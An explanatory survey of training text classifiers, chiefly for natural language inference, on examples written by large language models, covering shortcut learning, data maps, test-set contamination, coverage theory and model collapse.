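# Training classifiers on examples written by large language models to make them more robust

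## What it means to train a classifier on generated examples

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list: spam or legitimate mail, praise or complaint, harmful or harmless. Developers build one by collecting texts with their correct labels and adjusting a neural network until its output matches the labels. Those labelled texts used to come from people, which was slow and expensive. A large language model can now write them. The developer describes the task in a prompt, asks for examples of each label, and trains the classifier on the results. The language model is called the *generator*, and the texts it writes are called *generated* or *synthetic* examples.

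Generated examples are appealing partly because they cost little, and partly because they might make a classifier more robust. Here, *robustness* means accuracy on text that differs from the training data in source, domain, style or difficulty. A classifier that does well on one collection of text often does badly on another. A generator can write about almost any topic in almost any style, so it might fill gaps in human-written data.

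### Training and testing a classifier

Most published experiments start from an *encoder*, a network such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The developer adds a small layer that turns the encoder's output into one probability per label, then *fine-tunes* the whole network on labelled examples. The loss for an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right label. The loss is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and 1.6 when *p* is 0.2. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. With the usual output layer, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − *p* as the right label's score rises, so the rate is eighty times as high for an example at 0.2 as for one at 0.99. This is one reason the difficulty of generated examples matters as well as their number. One pass through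 the training set is an *epoch*, and three epochs is a common choice.

The developer measures the result by setting aside some labelled examples before training and computing accuracy on them afterwards. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, call success on such examples *in-distribution* generalization, because the examples come from the same distribution as the training set. They contrast it with *out-of-distribution* (OOD) generalization, which is success on examples from a different distribution. But the held-out examples share the accidental patterns of the collection they came from. If contradictions in the collection tend to contain the word "not", the held-out contradictions do too, and a classifier that has learned little beyond that association scores well on both the training and held-out examples. A cue of this kind, which predicts the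 label in the training data but not in general, is a *shortcut*.

### Natural language inference and its datasets

Much of the evidence on generated training data comes from a single task, natural language inference (NLI). The input is a pair of texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the right label is neutral. When Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI, they explained the labels to their writers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and one hypothesis for each:

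- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same photo. Without it, both could be true, since some dogs could run through a field while other pets sat on a couch. Bowman and colleagues adopted the convention because earlier datasets had left such cases undecided. It matters for generated data too, because a generator that follows a different convention will produce labels that differ from the human ones even when its reasoning is sound.

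SNLI has about 570,000 pairs. Around 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses from photo captions alone. Four more people labeled each pair in a tenth of the dataset. All five labels agreed on 58% of those pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's on 91%. Human labels are noisy, so a difference of a few points between two classifiers can lie within that noise.

Photo captions are a narrow kind of English, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a set of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. For the telephone premise "okay well i live in Carrollton", the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, since the speaker may rent a flat. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so the test data have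 a "matched" half from those genres and a "mismatched" half from the others. After training on MNLI, ESIM, one of the strongest networks of the time, scored 72.3% on matched and 72.1% on mismatched text, so its accuracy barely fell on new genres. But it scored only 60.7% on SNLI, against 86.7% when trained on SNLI itself. Evidently, the way examples are made can put text out-of-distribution, as can its topic.

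Collections of examples differ in the habits of their writers. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) calls the traces of these habits *annotation artifacts*. For example, a worker who must quickly write something false about a woman selling bamboo sticks adds a "not", while one who must write something merely possible adds a purpose, such as providing for her family. A simple bag-of-words classifier that received only the hypothesis still predicted the labels well, although the task makes no sense without the premise. Examples written by language models have artifacts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on pairs written by three language models, and the classifiers again far outperformed always guessing the most common label.

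Researchers built two further datasets to reveal failures that ordinary test sets miss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. Four networks that scored well on MNLI, including BERT, got nearly all of those pairs right but mostly scored under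 10% on the others, where guessing would give 50%.

The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one, so the rule is right 89% of the time it applies. The counterexamples make up less than a tenth of a percent of the training set. Even those may not help a network unlearn the rule, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and the network can learn a separate shortcut about negation instead. When the researchers added HANS-like examples to the training set, the failures became less severe. That result is the basic reason to write extra examples, since better data might reduce failures caused by gaps in the data.

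In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by paying people to write hypotheses that fooled a trained model. They had other people confirm the labels, retrained the model on the new pairs, and repeated the process for three rounds. In one example, the model labelled "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as entailment, although it contradicts its premise. The training set has about 163,000 pairs. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 92.6% on SNLI, 90.8% on matched MNLI and 31.1% on ANLI, slightly below chance. Part of that drop is by design, since the test items are ones that models of the same family got wrong. After further training on ANLI and a fact-checking dataset, the ANLI score rose to 53.7%, while the SNLI and MNLI scores hardly changed.

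These weaknesses persist in models newer than those of 2019. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy models kept. A fine-tuned RoBERTa and seven large language models that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. An eighth language model, which reasons before answering, did not show the same gap between the two datasets, but it was tested on only 400 items per task. Much of MNLI can therefore still be solved from the cues left after the nouns are deleted, so a gain on MNLI is weaker evidence of robustness than an equal gain on ANLI.

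### From a prompt to a training set

A developer who wants several thousand generated NLI pairs starts with a list of labels and a list of topics. Fixing the number of pairs per label keeps the classes balanced, and spreading the requests over many topics counteracts the generator's tendency to repeat a few typical scenes. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) chose topic areas for their main methods that do not occur in their out-of-distribution test sets, so that a gain could not come from covering the test topics.

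The developer then writes the prompt, which may include examples for the generator to imitate. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compared four versions: a plain task description with a target length; the same description with two human examples; one with examples of differing difficulty; and one that explicitly asked for ambiguous cases. The developer also sets how freely the generator samples its words. Looser sampling makes the examples more diverse in topic, style, wording and reasoning, but somewhat less fluent and less likely to follow the correct format.

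The raw output then needs filtering. Lago and colleagues estimated the overlap between each pair of texts as the share of word sequences they had in common, and used a cut-off of 0.4 to remove near-duplicates. They compared the generated texts with each other and with the human data that had supplied the prompt examples, since a generator may copy from its prompt. To end up with as many examples as the human dataset had, they often needed to generate 3 to 25 times that number.

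Labelling is a separate step from generating text, but it is easy to overlook because the request to the generator usually includes a label. Developers can simply keep that label, but a request for a neutral pair sometimes produces an entailment. A language model can check the label in a second pass. Stacey and colleagues collected eight predictions for each pair and kept the pair only if all eight agreed. People can also decide the label, as they did for the pairs that GPT-3 wrote for *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022). Models also commonly label text that people wrote. "Synthetic data" can mean any of these, and a poor result can come from unnatural text or from wrong labels, which need different remedies. Filtering by agreement tends to remove the pairs that are hard to label, but Stacey and colleagues found the check most useful on their most complex generated pairs.

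In the last step, training, the developer can add the generated examples to the human ones (*augmentation*), so the training set grows, or substitute them for some of the human ones (*replacement*), so its size stays the same. Stacey and colleagues held the total at 10,000 and replaced up to 500 pairs per label, or 1,500 in all, choosing the human pairs to drop at random. They did this partly to save money, because they were fine-tuning commercial models through the vendors' interfaces, which charge more for larger training sets (about $5 for one run of GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples). A developer who owns half a million human pairs and trains a small encoder has little reason to discard any, so augmentation is the realistic option. Replacement is a cleaner experiment, because augmentation changes both the kind of data and the amount.

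### Measuring difficulty with data maps

"Difficult" can mean difficult for people or difficult for a particular model. The most widely used measure in this literature is of the second sort. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, train a classifier on a dataset and record, at the end of each of the *E* epochs, the probability *p* that it gives to the right label of each training example. Two statistics then place the example on a *data map*. *Confidence* is the mean of those probabilities and *variability* is their standard deviation:

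$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e-\hat{\mu}\right)^2}$$

Three invented examples, each followed over five epochs, show how it works.

| Probability of the right label, epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | easy to learn |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | ambiguous |
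| 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | hard to learn |

For the ambiguous example, the squared distances from the mean of 0.52 are 0.1024, 0.0324, 0.0144, 0.0784 and 0.0004. They sum to 0.228, so their average is 0.0456, and the square root of that is 0.21. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a mean near either end leaves little room for spread. This is why plotted data maps have a curved outline, with the ambiguous examples bulging out in the middle.

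Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on a third of a dataset at a time, choosing the third by its place on the map. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, training on all the data gave 79.7% accuracy in-distribution and 86.0% on an older, independently written puzzle set. The most ambiguous third gave 78.7% and 87.6%, and the highest-confidence third gave 69.4% and 83.9%. On SNLI, the ambiguous third matched the full set in-distribution (92.2% against 92.0%) and did better on a diagnostic OOD set (63.5% against 61.8%). Both OOD gains are under two points, but they were achieved using a third of the data. The model still needed some easy examples. When it was trained on 17% or less of WinoGrande, all from the ambiguous end, it learned nothing, but replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough for it to learn again.

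Examples in the hard-to-learn region often have the wrong label. To test this, the researchers flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training set, and the flipped examples moved towards low confidence. They then trained a detector on the confidence score alone, ran it on the original data and checked a sample by hand. In the SNLI sample, 76% of the pairs the detector flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the pairs it did not flag. Anyone who selects or generates examples for difficulty therefore risks collecting label noise.

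A data map describes a dataset relative to one model, so an example can be ambiguous for RoBERTa but clear to any reader. Making the map also requires labeling every example and training the model on it, so its regions are awkward targets for a generator. Lago and colleagues tested whether prompts can produce examples that fall in a chosen region. The generated sentiment and emotion examples were mostly easier than human ones. Prompts that mentioned difficulty, including the one that asked for ambiguous cases, did not shift confidence or variability in a consistent direction. The generators were open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such prompts better.

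### What a claim of improved robustness must survive

A fair comparison of generated and human examples first requires training sets of equal size. If one classifier trained on 60,000 examples including generated ones and the other on 10,000, a difference in accuracy would be weak evidence about the effect of who wrote them. An augmentation study can meet this requirement with a control that adds the same number of human examples. Stacey and colleagues ran the equivalent control for replacement by swapping in other human pairs, chosen at random. Accuracy on their challenging out-of-distribution sets went from 59.6% to 59.5%, so swapping alone had almost no effect. When sizes are equal, generated data can also perform worse than human data. Lago and colleagues compared equal numbers of generated and human examples for classifying movie-review sentiment on five levels. Accuracy on the original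 test set was 38–43% with data from four generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters, against 58% with human data. They found a similar gap on Yelp reviews.

The test set should also be absent from the generator's own training data. If the generator learned from ANLI, for example, it may write close copies of ANLI test items when asked for tricky pairs, and the classifier then trains on them. This is easy to miss because the classifier never sees the test set directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one recent base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in a standard coding test word for word with their solutions, and 85% of the questions in a science test with their answers, none of which were in its prompt. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figures were 9% and zero. The audit covered twenty benchmarks, but none of the NLI sets.

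For NLI, the most direct evidence on whether models have seen test text comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who searched the public pre-training data of the OLMo 2 models for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found the premises of about 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 21% of those in MNLI, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. ANLI's early premises are Wikipedia passages, so the models had most likely seen the source text but rarely the test pairs. Most generators have closed training data, so the same search is not possible for them. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have trained on some of the OOD test sets.

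Writing the test set after the generator's training has ended is safer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with 368 pairs, whose premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and whose labels held up when human volunteers checked them. Language models wrote the hypotheses for 316 of the pairs. This is harmless for their purpose, but it would be a flaw in a test of a classifier trained on generated text, because the test would resemble the training data in the respect under study.

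Random variation between training runs can be much larger on out-of-distribution tests than on in-distribution ones. In *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object (the doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor), scores ranged from 0% to 66%. A single run with generated data and a single run without could therefore differ by dozens of points on such a test by chance. Even five runs per condition may be too few. Stacey and colleagues found that choosing human examples on which the model was most uncertain raised accuracy on the challenging sets by 1.45 points, but the difference was statistically significant only when they used twenty random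 seeds instead of five.

Prompting the generator to do the classification itself is the check that studies most often leave out. If the generator labels the OOD test set better than the trained classifier does, the generated examples have transferred only part of an ability the generator already had. Stacey and colleagues used the same model as generator and classifier, which makes the comparison easy. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few solved examples, scored 85.0% on SNLI and 64.8% on the challenging OOD sets. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 human SNLI pairs raised the SNLI score to 92.5% but lowered the OOD score to 59.6%. Using their most complex generated pairs instead brought the OOD score to 60.9%, which is better than ordinary fine-tuning but still worse than no fine-tuning. On the same OOD sets, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 76.9% when prompted, 65.9% after fine-tuning on human pairs, and 68.7%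 after fine-tuning on the generated pairs.

Prompting has become harder to beat since then. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, a short instruction and no examples, and it scored 88.9% on MNLI and 75.2% on ANLI. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.8% on MNLI, and a larger RoBERTa with ANLI in its training data scored 56.1% on ANLI. The small classifier's remaining advantage is mostly cost. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared prompted models with a logistic regression trained entirely on generated text, over several tasks and languages, and judged the regression a viable substitute. Its developer pays for the generator once, to build the training set, while a developer who prompts a commercial model pays for every text it classifies.

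## Theory of when learning from generated text carries over to real text

A classifier trained on generated examples is trained on one probability distribution, the generator's distribution *Q*, and then used on another, the distribution *P* of real inputs. The same mathematics applies whether *P* is the source of an existing human dataset, where the question is in-distribution accuracy, or any text the classifier is later used on, where the question is robustness. A developer can usually reduce the error on *Q* by generating more examples, and the theory concerns when a low error on *Q* implies a low error on *P*.

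Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, answer this for tasks with two labels. They assume that a given input has the same probability of each label in generated and real data, so *P* and *Q* differ only in which inputs occur and how often. This assumption is optimistic, because generated text is sometimes mislabeled, but it isolates the effect of the inputs. They judge a classifier by its *excess error*, which is how much more often it errs than the best possible classifier.

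### Coverage and the density ratio

The central quantity is the *density ratio*, which is how common an input is among real inputs divided by how common it is among generated ones. Suppose inputs come in three types, and real and generated texts are alike within each type.

| Type | Share of real inputs | Share of generated inputs | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 4 |
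| C | 10% | 0% | infinite |

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of generated inputs. If all the errors fall on A, it gets one A input in 95 wrong, or 0.74% of real inputs. If they all fall on B, it gets a fifth of B wrong, or 4% of real inputs. The error rate measured on a held-out set from the same generator is 1% in both cases. Type C can add up to 10 percentage points, because no generated example constrains what the classifier does there, so the worst-case error rate on real inputs is 14%.

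Without type C, the real error could never exceed four times the generated error. Odunlami and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the density ratio has a ceiling, then after training on *n* generated examples the excess error on real inputs is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon + r_n}$$

Here *ε* measures how far the best network of the chosen design falls short of the true label probabilities, and *r_n* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Training on real data gives a guarantee of the same form, so the ceiling on the ratio affects only the constant. The guarantee weakens if the ratio has no ceiling but is very large only on inputs that the generator rarely produces. If the average of the squared ratio is still finite, the square root becomes a fourth root. When *ε* is zero, halving the guaranteed error then takes 256 times as many examples instead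 of 16 times. Real networks usually learn much faster than such guarantees imply, but the comparison shows how many more examples training can need when the generator rarely produces some real inputs.

The paper also reports a small simulation in which the real inputs lay on a ring and the generated ones on a disk that contained it. Over 100 runs, networks trained on generated points improved at about the same rate as networks trained on real points. With few examples, though, results for the networks trained on generated points varied much more from run to run, because sometimes hardly any of those points landed on the ring. The paper recommends generating many more examples than one would collect from real data.

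In theory, language models meet the coverage condition because they give every possible next word some probability above zero. They could therefore produce any text of finite length, and the ratio of real to generated probability is finite everywhere. But the ratio can be very large. If some kind of text makes up 10% of real inputs and one in a million generated ones, the ratio is 100,000, and a developer who generates 10,000 examples will almost certainly get none of that kind, which in practice is the same as no coverage. Common sampling settings also discard the least likely words at each step, which sets some probabilities to exactly zero, and the prompt narrows the range of text further. No one can check the condition directly, because nobody knows the true probability of a real text.

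### What can go wrong where coverage is missing

Two classifiers can both be right on every A and B input while one is also right on C and the other is wrong on all of it. They score the same on generated data, no matter how much is generated. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, in general, if a network is flexible enough to represent such a classifier, some setting of its weights is almost optimal on generated inputs and almost as bad as possible on real inputs the generator doesn't cover. If the generator covers no real inputs and the labels are certain, the error of that network on real inputs approaches 100%.

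A classifier trained on generated texts can fail on real ones even if the two are very close. A common measure of closeness is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting every real input very slightly produces a distribution that is a tiny distance from the original but can have no inputs in common with it. A network that is sensitive enough to such small shifts can label the two versions differently.

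This kind of failure has occurred in text with human-written data. Counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut are rare in MNLI and common in HANS, with a density ratio above 500. A classifier that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.1 points of accuracy on MNLI-like data but 50 points on HANS. Consistent with this, the 100 BERT runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen scored almost the same on MNLI but varied widely on HANS.

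Ordinary training won't necessarily find the bad classifier. To compare the worst case with the typical one, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four image generators drew new pictures from the captions. Three generators made one picture per caption and the slowest made 1,000 in all, for a total of 32,200.

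A classifier trained to tell real photographs from generated ones did so almost perfectly. Perfect separation would mean that the two distributions have no images in common, so these generators probably cover little of the real distribution, even though many of their images look photorealistic. The researchers then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. An ordinary network can therefore classify generated images well and fail on almost all real ones, but the researchers had to invert the labels on real images to produce this result, and they think it would almost certainly never arise in a normal training run.

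They also trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images alone. Within each generator, networks with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones, with an *r*² of up to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Since the images were separable, the researchers attribute this to neural networks' tendency to extend what they have learned to nearby inputs in a sensible way. The correlation is useful for choosing between architectures, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the real error, because *r*² would be exactly 1 even if the real error were always three times the generated error.

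The experiment used images, and I expect two differences to matter for text. First, each generated image copied the content of one real image, so the generated set could not lack a whole kind of scene. A developer who prompts for NLI pairs by topic does not match them to real examples, so missing kinds of example are the more likely failure. Second, the 90 networks started from random weights, whereas text classifiers usually start from a pre-trained encoder. Pre-training may help them on inputs the training data doesn't cover, although the BERT runs were also pre-trained and their results on HANS still varied widely.

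### A guarantee that depends on smoothness

Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee, even with no overlap at all, by limiting how abruptly labels can change. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's score, positive for one label and negative for the other, and let *f*\*(*x*) be the corresponding score computed from the true label probabilities. Suppose that a step of length 1 changes *f* by at most *L* and *f*\* by at most *L*\*. Around any generated input that the classifier labels as the best classifier would, neither score can then change sign within the distance

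$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

If the classifier's score on a generated example is 3 and *L* is 2, its answer cannot change within a distance of 1.5. If the true score is 1 and *L*\* is 1, the right answer cannot change within a distance of 1. Every real input closer than 1 to the example therefore gets the right label. The excess error on real inputs is at most the share of them that lie outside all such neighbourhoods.

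Whether text satisfies this depends on how distance is measured. If it is the number of changed words, NLI fails badly, because "the actor paid the judge" and "the judge paid the actor" contain the same words and can need different labels. Distance in an encoder's representation may follow meaning better, but the right label must still change slowly with that distance, and it doesn't if the representation mostly reflects word overlap. Topic classification is more likely to satisfy it, since changing one word rarely changes the topic. Ordinary fine-tuning also puts no firm limit on *L*. The neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the right label becomes uncertain, so the guarantee is weakest around ambiguous examples.

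### What wrong labels add

The results so far assume that the generator's labels follow the same rule as the real ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop that assumption. They studied classifiers trained in one domain and used in another, and their results apply if the generated data play the part of the training domain. For a classifier *h*,

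$$\epsilon_P(h) \le \epsilon_Q(h) + d_1(Q,P) + \min\left\{E_Q|f_Q-f_P|,\ E_P|f_Q-f_P|\right\}$$

The left side is the error on real data, and the first term on the right is the error on generated data. The second term is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that *Q* and *P* give to the same set of inputs. The last term is the average disagreement between the generator's labelling rule *f_Q* and the true rule *f_P*.

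The harm from labeling disagreement depends on whether the generator's mistakes are consistent or random. Suppose that *P* and *Q* are identical and that the generator consistently mislabels one kind of pair, which makes up 8% of inputs, perhaps because it ignores SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same photo. A classifier that learns the generated labels perfectly has no error on generated data and 8% error on real data, the most the bound allows, and more generated examples don't help. Now suppose that 8% of the labels are flipped at random. The right label is still the more common one for every kind of input, so a classifier can learn the true rule, though it needs more data than it would with clean labels. It will then disagree with 8% of the generated labels but make no errors on real data.

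A language model that mislabels one pair will probably mislabel similar pairs too, so its mistakes are likely to be consistent. The density ratio multiplies the effect of these mistakes on real accuracy. In the three-type example, wrong labels on 1% of generated examples, all in B, reduce real accuracy by 4 points. Keeping only the examples on which repeated predictions agree, as Stacey and colleagues did, removes unstable labels but not consistent mistakes. If the filter also discards half of the B examples and none of A, because B is harder to label, B's density ratio rises from 4 to 7.8.

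Ben-David and colleagues considered *d*₁ too strict, and it is impossible to estimate reliably from samples. They replaced it with a divergence that counts only the differences that matter to the available classifiers:

$$\epsilon_P(h) \le \epsilon_Q(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(Q,P) + \lambda$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of unlabelled texts grows. *H* is the set of classifiers that training can return. Half the divergence is the largest gap between how often two members of *H* disagree on generated inputs and how often they disagree on real ones. *λ* is the lowest total error, real plus generated, that any single member of *H* can reach. If the generator consistently mislabels 8% of inputs, no classifier can satisfy both sets of labels and *λ* is at least 8%.

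In the three-type example, two classifiers that disagree only on type A disagree on 95% of generated inputs and 70% of real ones, a gap of 25 points. If the labels are correct, the bound on real error for a classifier with 1% error on generated data is therefore 26%, compared with the 14% worked out above. The bound is loose because it ignores which types of input the errors fall on.

The researchers tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using clothing reviews as the target and linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs. They estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell source reviews from clothing reviews. Classifiers trained on products whose reviews were easier to tell from clothing reviews had a higher error on clothing reviews. The bound's numerical value was useless, though, because for books and DVDs the divergence term alone was well above one half, the error rate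 of random guessing. A modern network that can easily tell generated from human text would push this term close to its maximum. The bound also doesn't separate harmless differences, such as neater punctuation, from ones that affect the label. Estimating *λ* requires labelled real examples.

### The best mix of real and generated examples

A developer who has some labelled real examples must decide how much weight they should get. Ben-David and colleagues give the real examples a total weight of *α* and the others 1 − *α*. Leaving out constants and slowly changing factors, the bound on the real error varies with *α* as

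$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{m_P}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_Q}} + (1-\alpha)A$$

where *m_P* and *m_Q* are the numbers of real and generated examples, *d* measures the flexibility of the classifier, and *A* is half the divergence plus *λ*. The first term is the error from having too few examples, and the second is the bias of the generated ones. More generated examples reduce only the first.

Once there are *d*/*A*² real examples, the best weight for generated data is therefore zero, even if the supply is unlimited. With values resembling those of the review experiment (*d* = 1,601 and *A* = 0.715), this threshold is about 3,130 real examples. Halving *A* raises it to about 12,500. Below the threshold, both sources help. With 1,000 real and 10,000 generated examples, the formula gives the real ones 27% of the weight, so each counts as much as 3.8 generated ones. These numbers are for a linear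 classifier over word counts and do not apply to a pre-trained encoder, but the reason for the threshold does.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, reach a different rule. They treat generated data as a *regularizer*, something that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of a small dataset. Too little weight on it leaves the model sensitive to individual real examples, and too much pulls the model towards the generator's distribution, so the error is U-shaped in the weight. If the generator is perfect, the best weight is 1 and more generated data is always better. For a simpler model, kernel regression, they derive the best number of generated examples *M* for *N* real ones:

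$$M^* \propto \left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\right)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}} N^{\frac{12r+1}{16r+1}}$$

Here *σ*² is the noise in the real labels, *D* is the discrepancy between the generator and the truth, and *r*, which is at least one half, describes how smooth the problem is. The best number of generated examples rises with the noise in the real labels and falls as the generator gets worse. The exponent on *N* lies between 0.75 and 0.78, so a developer with ten times as many real examples should use about six times as many generated ones.

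Unlike the Ben-David bound, this formula never gives zero, partly because only the generated data limit overfitting in this set-up. A developer who can limit overfitting in other ways, such as with a pre-trained encoder or early stopping, has less need for generated data.

Shidani and colleagues tested the idea on small photographs and on brain scans. With 100 real scans and 25 to 800 generated ones, the error followed the predicted U-shaped curve, which became sharper when they degraded the generator. They suggest one to two generated examples per real one, but the theory does not determine that number. On their image data, the formula gave a best ratio of 1.96, close to the observed 2, when they measured variance on the original pixel scale, but 0.12 when they normalized the data first. Text has no such natural scale, so the best ratio for text has to come from experiments that vary it.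 Their advice is compatible with Odunlami and colleagues' advice to generate very many examples, which applies to training on generated data alone.

Their extension to domain shift is most relevant to robustness. When the real training examples come from a different source than the target texts the classifier will be used on, they are biased too, and generated examples deserve more weight if they are closer to the target than the real ones are. In the three-type example, a human dataset of only type A would cover 70% of real inputs, while the generated one covers 90%. Shidani and colleagues trained on brain scans from one organization and tested on scans from another. Generated scans that resembled the target improved results substantially, but when the generated scans were degraded, adding more scans from the first organization could work better. Their generator had been trained on scans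 from the target organization. A language model has a comparable advantage only if its training text included something like the target.

### Why model collapse is a different situation

Warnings about training on generated data often refer to *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for what happens when each generation of a generative model learns from the previous one's output. The models first lose the rare parts of the original distribution and may eventually produce almost no variety. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation,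 the model responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

When each model trains on the previous model's output, types of example can disappear, and the simplest cause is sampling. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data and writes 1,000 examples to train the next model. The chance that a type with a 10% share is missing from the first batch is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. But its share drifts a little each round, and a type that reaches zero can't return. Over unlimited rounds, it disappears with probability 90%. A developer who generates one dataset and trains a classifier on it runs only the first round, and the classifier's errors never return to the generator.

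In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) turn this distinction into a precise condition for networks of models that learn from one another. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from traces back only to stable sources, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. It can therefore avoid collapse even when trained entirely on generated data. A model trained mostly on natural data can still collapse if the rest of its data comes from models that learn only from each other. They prove this for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a broader family of statistical models.

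Avoiding collapse in this sense means only that the error stays within some fixed multiple of what the same amount of real data would give, and the proofs assume that every model starts from good data about the same target. A single round with a biased generator can still produce the 14% error of the three-type example. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) find eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argue that the most alarming results depend on deleting all real data after each round, which developers have no reason to do. But they regard the loss of rare kinds of data as a real threat. That is the part of the collapse literature that matters for classifiers, since a generator can omit a rare type in its first batch.

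A classifier project can still create the conditions for collapse if each fine-tuned model writes the training examples for the next round. Stacey and colleagues ran only one round, in which they fine-tuned a model on examples it had written. The usual protection is to keep the real examples in every round, but *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even then.

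## How the text of generated examples differs from human text

Without training a classifier, researchers can look for kinds of text that a generator seldom writes. They sample its output, measure how varied it is, and compare it with text that people wrote for the same task.

### Four measures of diversity

Suppose a generator writes four premises for an NLI dataset:

1. A man walks his dog.
2. A man walks his dog.
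3. A man strolls with his dog.
4. The court rejected the appeal.

The *duplicate rate* is the share of texts that repeat an earlier one, here one in four. It does not count the paraphrase in the third premise.

The *distinct n-gram ratio* is the number of distinct word sequences of length *n* divided by the total number of such sequences. The four premises contain 17 pairs of neighbouring words, 11 of them distinct, so the ratio for *n* = 2 is 0.65. The third premise describes the same scene but adds three new pairs, so rewording alone can raise the ratio. *Self-BLEU* averages the overlap in word sequences over pairs of texts, so a higher score means less variety. It has the same weakness, since rewording alone can lower it.

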